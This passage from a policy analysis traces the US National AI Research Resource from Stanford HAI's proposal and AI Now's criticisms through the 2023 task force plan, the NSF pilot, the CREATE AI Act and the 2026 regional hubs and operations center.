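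The critics' arguments about privacy were stronger, and Omaar agreed that some of their concerns about data protection and security were real. The two groups wanted the project paused because no one had established good practice for opening government records to AI researchers on this scale. They added that companies might later reuse academic models for unapproved purposes. Ho and colleagues did not want a pause, but they recommended starting with less sensitive data, such as satellite images, and adding tax and veterans' records later under tighter controls. In March 2020, by contrast, Li and Etchemendy had made health records central to their case.

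The two groups also objected to presenting AI as a race with China, because companies could then portray regulation as a threat to the national interest. Ho and colleagues did not answer this objection directly. Like Congress, they started from the premise that the United States should keep its lead in AI.

### Corporate money in academic research

Soon after the comment, Whittaker argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that corporate influence on AI research went well beyond who owned the computers. Whittaker wrote that the decade's celebrated progress in AI came mainly from data and computing concentrated in a few companies, not from "fundamental scientific breakthroughs", and that academics who depended on those companies were therefore poorly placed to criticize them. Whittaker compared this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and helped to punish dissenters.

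The history is probably too one-sided, since the Transformer and the variational autoencoder needed little computing. But universities may still depend on companies to test even important new ideas at full scale. If so, renting computers from those companies would make more researchers dependent on corporate tools, even if the government paid.

In the white paper, Ho and colleagues disclosed, without giving amounts, that HAI received financial and cloud computing support from Amazon's cloud division, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, another AI company. Ho's laboratory had also received computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and co-author Jennifer King had received research gifts from Facebook, Mozilla and Accenture in an earlier job. Several of these companies stood to gain if the government rented computers.

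Ho and colleagues stated that no donor or company was involved in researching or producing the white paper. HAI's policy also barred donors from dictating research topics or controlling publication. However, employees of IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI attended the feedback session, and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz was a guest lecturer or interviewee, so the companies could still offer opinions.

The white paper was less independent of HAI. The listing for the Stanford Law School course that produced it, *Creating a National Research Cloud*, promised a public report "on behalf of HAI". Etchemendy reviewed the full text. Li lectured to the class and had a seat on the task force that would receive the recommendations.

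The conclusions are some evidence that donors did not control the work. Ho and colleagues found that renting computers from Amazon could cost several times as much as owning them, and recommended testing a public alternative to the donors' own products. They did recommend renting at first, which would have brought the cloud companies business, but there were good practical reasons for that. Corporate support could still have made Ho and colleagues less likely to question whether universities needed so much computing.

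### AI Now's later statements

AI Now continued its criticism after the government launched a pilot in January 2024 that combined public supercomputers with resources offered by companies. Myers West, by then co-executive director, told Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) that companies often restricted which researchers or projects could use what they offered. She expected the money for a full program to go mainly to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and beyond them to Nvidia. She described the original plan as essentially a set of licensing contracts for cloud companies, but that description is hard to reconcile with the task force's intention to include on-site machines.

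In May 2024, a group of senators proposed $32 billion for AI research and development. Kak and Myers West warned that this money, too, could strengthen the companies that supplied AI's infrastructure. *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), by Accountable Tech, AI Now and others, called for public spending to serve the public instead of enriching the industry, and for stronger enforcement of competition law.

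The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) does not mention the research resource but extends the argument to the whole AI market. Cloud companies profit from controlling computing if it stays scarce, but they can also gain if AI becomes more efficient, because their costs fall and demand may rise. Public investment also protects them from losses if they build too many data centers. AI Now cited an estimate that the largest cloud companies would host 60% to 65% of all AI work by 2030. This forecast measures something different from Omaar's 10%, but it makes the cloud companies' role look much less marginal.

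AI Now's figures also suggest that the research resource would be a minor source of income for big technology companies, which it said spent more than $180 billion on data centers and infrastructure in 2024. The full resource would cost $2.6 billion, according to Marketplace. Even if all of that money went to the companies, it would equal only about 1.4% of what they spent that year. The objection is therefore stronger when it is about researchers' dependence on company tools, which could matter even if the sums are small.

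Much of this dispute is over facts. Spending records could show what share of the money goes to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a public pilot could test both the cost estimates and AI Now's claim that only large companies can provide the service. Researchers could also track whether academics who use company clouds become less willing to criticize those companies, though the effect of the cloud would be hard to separate from that of grants and job offers.

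The rest of the dispute depends on what AI research is for. HAI wanted more people to be able to build and examine AI, so its case would largely hold if public machines were cheap and reliable. Myers West told Marketplace that wider access was not necessarily the right goal, and wanted the public to decide first which problems AI should help solve. In 2021, AI Now and Data & Society advised the task force against shared research infrastructure altogether, so they could accept that public machines worked well and still oppose them.

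## From the law to a working service

### The task force

The White House and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the task force on June 10, 2021, almost six weeks after the legal deadline for appointing it. The co-chairs were Lynne Parker of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Erwin Gianchandani of NSF. Frederick Streitz of the Department of Energy and Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology held the other government seats. The White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021) also named four academics: Fei-Fei Li, Julia Lane of New York University, Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego, and Dan Stanzione of the University of Texas at Austin. The remaining members were Andrew Moore of Google, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI,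 Daniela Braga of the data company DefinedCrowd, and Mark Dean, who had retired after working at IBM and the University of Tennessee.

Some members had a stake in the dispute over renting computers. Google, which sold cloud computing, had a seat on the task force, but Amazon and Microsoft did not. Norman directed one public computing center, the San Diego Supercomputer Center (*SDSC Director Michael Norman Named to Federal Task Force*, 2021), and Stanzione directed another, the Texas Advanced Computing Center. With both of them as members, the task force was never very likely to recommend renting everything from technology companies.

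The members first met on July 28, 2021. Over the next year and a half they held 11 public meetings, consulted 65 experts and twice asked the public for written comments. Manish Parashar of NSF replaced Gianchandani as co-chair in October 2021, and Tess DeBlanc-Knowles of the White House science office replaced Parker, the other co-chair, in August 2022.

### HAI's response to the interim report

The task force published its interim report on May 25, 2022. The White House's *Bridging the Resource Divide for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022) asked for comments on the report's recommendations and how to carry them out.

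HAI replied in July with *Feedback on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Task Force’s Interim Report*. Ho, King and colleagues (2022) agreed with a large majority of the recommendations, which they said "aligned very closely with our white paper". They wanted the government to admit only researchers at US colleges and universities for the first three years of a pilot. They also asked for a "dual investment strategy" for computing, presumably the white paper's combination of renting and building, and for a tiered review of proposals and their ethics.

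In its final report, the task force recommended giving academics priority but also opening access to nonprofits, federal agencies and small companies with certain federal research grants. It also recommended a mix of commercial and publicly run computers, and stricter review for larger requests.

HAI may not deserve the credit for either. NSF's existing program for sharing supercomputers, ACCESS, also offers quick approval for small requests and competitive review for large ones. HAI's agreement with the interim report is not an independent endorsement, since Li had helped write it.

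### The $2.6 billion plan

The NAIRR Task Force finished in January 2023, about two months late. Its report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, an average of about $433 million a year. That was less than half the low end of the $1 billion to $10 billion a year that Li had suggested in 2020.

The lower number is also better supported. The task force based it on recent prices for advanced computing, data and software, and on estimates of how many researchers would use the service and how fast their numbers would grow. However, it assessed those needs before ChatGPT, released in November 2022, enlarged the field.

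Most of the money, $2.25 billion, would pay for computers, data and other resources. The government would invest $750 million every two years in resources that would last six years, so some of the equipment would always be fairly new. This partly answers Etchemendy's worry about obsolescence. Running the service would cost another $55 million to $65 million a year, and an outside evaluation would cost $5 million a year.

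One federal agency would house the program and pay an independent organization, the "operating entity", to run it day to day. Senior officials from several agencies would form a steering committee to set the program's direction. Agencies would hold competitions to choose computing providers, and the operating entity would connect them through a single website rather than run all the computers itself. It would also take advice from four boards, on science, technology, ethics and users' needs. The ethics board would include experts in privacy and civil rights.

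The task force left the balance between public machines and commercial clouds to the outcome of those competitions, so the main dispute over the proposal remained open. It did want at least one supercomputer able to train a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which meant the service was intended for large experiments as well as many small users.

Researchers would get credits for computing time or storage, either from a federal agency or by applying to the operating entity. Staff would decide on small requests, worth about $1,000 or enough for one class for a semester, in less than two weeks. Expert panels would review larger requests every quarter. Researchers would not automatically get a basic allocation, as Ho and colleagues had proposed, but small requests would be easy to make.

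The task force proposed two data zones. NAIRR-Open would serve ordinary scientific work, and NAIRR-Secure would hold legally protected information such as health records. But researchers who wanted restricted government data would still need approval through each agency's existing process. The service could give them a safe place to analyze Medicare records without providing the access to them that HAI had wanted.

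The task force also put more weight than HAI had on who becomes an AI researcher. It reported that Black students earned about 2% of the AI doctorates awarded to US residents in 2020 and Hispanic students 7%, well below their shares of the population. The figures don't show that a shortage of computing causes this gap. The task force made greater diversity one of its plan's four goals, alongside innovation, research capacity and trustworthy AI.

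### The pilot

The task force asked Congress to authorize and fund the full service at once, and suggested a pilot that could start in the meantime. Only the pilot went ahead, after President Biden required it in an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. NSF launched it in January 2024, and Axios (2024) reported that it would last two years.

NSF runs the pilot with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* that the partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. President Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, but the pilot kept running past its planned two years.

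According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026), the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. NSF counted more than 800 research projects, a figure that probably leaves out most of the teaching. The task force had found about 2,000 computer science professors who had published at least one AI paper since 2016. The pilot also serves other sciences, so it must have reached fewer than 900 of those professors, but it is clearly more than a token program.

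It is less clear how far the pilot falls short of demand. NSF wrote that it had "demonstrated both the demand for and the impact of" a national approach, but did not say how many applicants were turned away or how much less computing successful applicants received than they had requested. A 2024 survey of academic AI researchers suggests that the need was large. The typical respondent had access to about four graphics chips at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites that survey and adds that companies produced nearly 90% of that year's notable AI models. Epoch AI found none from a university.

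The pilot has users in all 50 states, so Etchemendy's college in Kansas can now take part, but one large university is enough to put a state on the list. Allen and Taufer reported that the most research-intensive universities supplied about 71% of the users of NSF's shared computing from 2014 to 2023 and took roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These figures mostly predate the pilot, so they suggest a risk for shared services open to everyone but don't measure how the pilot has been used.

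### Dependence on companies, and government data

AI Now and Data & Society had predicted that the resource would deepen universities' dependence on a few technology companies. A proper test would compare the hours of computing researchers used on public and company machines. Counting partners does not settle the question, because one might contribute a supercomputer and another a small allowance of credits.

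One NSF grant shows how dependence could develop. In December 2024, Bruch (2024) reported that NSF would pay the San Diego Supercomputer Center to help pilot projects use Nvidia's DGX Cloud, a service that rents out the company's AI systems. The center's staff would set up a dedicated system for each research group, monitor its performance and work out how best to run the projects.

The money went to a public university rather than to Nvidia, which counts against the critics' prediction about who would be paid. But the government was paying to train researchers on one company's platform, and their expertise may be hard to transfer. Computing that a company provides for free can therefore still cost the public money.

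Government data was half of HAI's original request, but there is much less to report about it. NSF's plans for 2026 connect the resource with two other NSF programs, one that builds national data systems for AI research and one that makes existing scientific datasets more useful. Bruch gave biomedicine, fusion energy and materials science as examples of fields that would benefit. In announcing those plans, neither Bruch nor NSF mentioned the Medicare, TRICARE or veterans' records that Li and Etchemendy had used to make their case.

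### The CREATE AI Act

An executive order can start a pilot, but a later president can cancel it. The CREATE AI Act (Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence) would put the resource into law. Members of Congress first introduced it in 2023, and Russell Wald of HAI called for its passage in an article. The House Science Committee approved it on September 11, 2024, but that Congress ended without enacting it.

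Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the bill in March 2025 with a change that would let the service accept donations from companies and federal agencies. The sponsors said this would avoid "a massive new federal expenditure". The bill also did not specify an amount of funding. The Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments and industrial laboratories, warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that NSF would have to take money from other programs if Congress provided none, and that private donations were unlikely to make up the difference.

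That warning looks stronger now. Allen and Taufer reported that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal year 2025, although its total funding held steady, and that it funded 19% of proposals, down from 26%. Paying for a computing service out of the same budget would make grants scarcer still, and some researchers who gained computing time could lose the money they need to hire students.

Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker reintroduced the Senate version on April 29, 2026. Their reasons had changed little since 2020. Young said the country "cannot cede leadership in AI development to China", according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. In the House, Obernolte relied on the access argument, telling colleagues that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors by large companies".

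The House Science Committee approved the bill again on June 25, 2026, by 29 votes to 0, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The text it approved, apart from a small amendment on making resources work together, was the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026). It differs from the task force's plan in several ways:

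| | Task force plan, 2023 | House committee text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $2.6 billion over six years | No amount |
| Condition for starting | Congress authorizes and funds it | NSF's director judges the pilot a success |
| Stated purposes | Innovation, diversity, capacity, trustworthy AI | AI research, workforce skills, research capacity |
| Performance review | Independent outside evaluator | Annual reports by the organization that runs it |
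| Cost to users | Mainly free, with fees for extra use | A free tier that depends on appropriations, with optional fees |

The bill's most important flaw is its lack of funding. It would guarantee a free tier, but NSF would set the tier's size according to the funds Congress appropriates, so it could be very small. The weaker evaluation is a more avoidable flaw. The bill doesn't define a successful pilot, and after the pilot the operator would review its own performance.

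The bill would do little to open government records. It would authorize agencies to contribute resources "as practicable and appropriate", so the agencies that hold the data would decide whether to share it. At the same meeting, the committee approved a separate bill that would require the creation of voluntary guidelines for making federal data easier to use in training AI.

The unanimous committee vote is a good sign, but the same committee had approved the earlier version 21 months before. In early September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) still listed the June vote as the bill's latest action. The bill had 26 Democratic and 9 Republican sponsors, a wider base than the task force bill had in 2020. Its endorsers included the Information Technology Industry Council (a trade group) and the American branch of the engineering society IEEE.

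CRA expected that the bill would have to be attached to a larger package, as the task force legislation had been attached to the defense bill. One candidate is a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would combine the resource with safety rules for the most advanced AI models and override many state AI laws. The draft might get the resource a vote in the full House, but it would also tie an uncontroversial research program to one of the most disputed questions in AI policy.

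### The regional hubs and the operations center

On August 4, 2026, without waiting for Congress to build a longer-term service, NSF announced the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, a $100 million program in which state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies will work together to give researchers and students more computing. The hubs are separate from the NAIRR but will coordinate with it. They may help with the problem Allen and Taufer described, because a regional partnership can train people at colleges that have no specialists of their own. However, poorer states may find it harder to attract partners with money.

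The NAIRR Operations Center is part of the resource itself. NSF invited proposals for it in September 2025 and a year later awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two centers will build the national website, coordinate the public and private providers, train and support users, and take over suitable functions from the pilot. These duties make up most of the job the task force designed for its operating entity.

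Both institutions had a leader on that task force. Norman no longer directs the San Diego center, but Stanzione still heads the one in Texas. The overlap is only weak evidence of favoritism, because NSF held a competition more than two years after the task force finished, and few American institutions have run national-scale computing services.

The award is worth $7 million a year, while the task force thought the operating entity would need $55 million to $65 million. NSF may have given the center a narrower job, and other programs will cover some of the costs. Even so, a budget about one-eighth the size will probably mean fewer staff to support inexperienced users, who need the most help.

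The award also pays for coordination rather than large new computers. Those will have to come from companies, other agencies and other NSF projects, including the Texas center's Leadership-Class Computing Facility. Stanzione said the facility would provide computing and data infrastructure that NAIRR users will need "for discovery at scale". Public machines will therefore be a substantial part of the service, as Ho and colleagues had recommended.

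In June 2025, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* described the resource as not yet fully authorized or funded. The operations center and the hubs have since added a total of $135 million, about 5% of the task force's budget. That sum understates what researchers can use because it excludes the pilot's own costs, donated computing and NSF's spending on supercomputers. It is still far below $750 million in new resources every two years.
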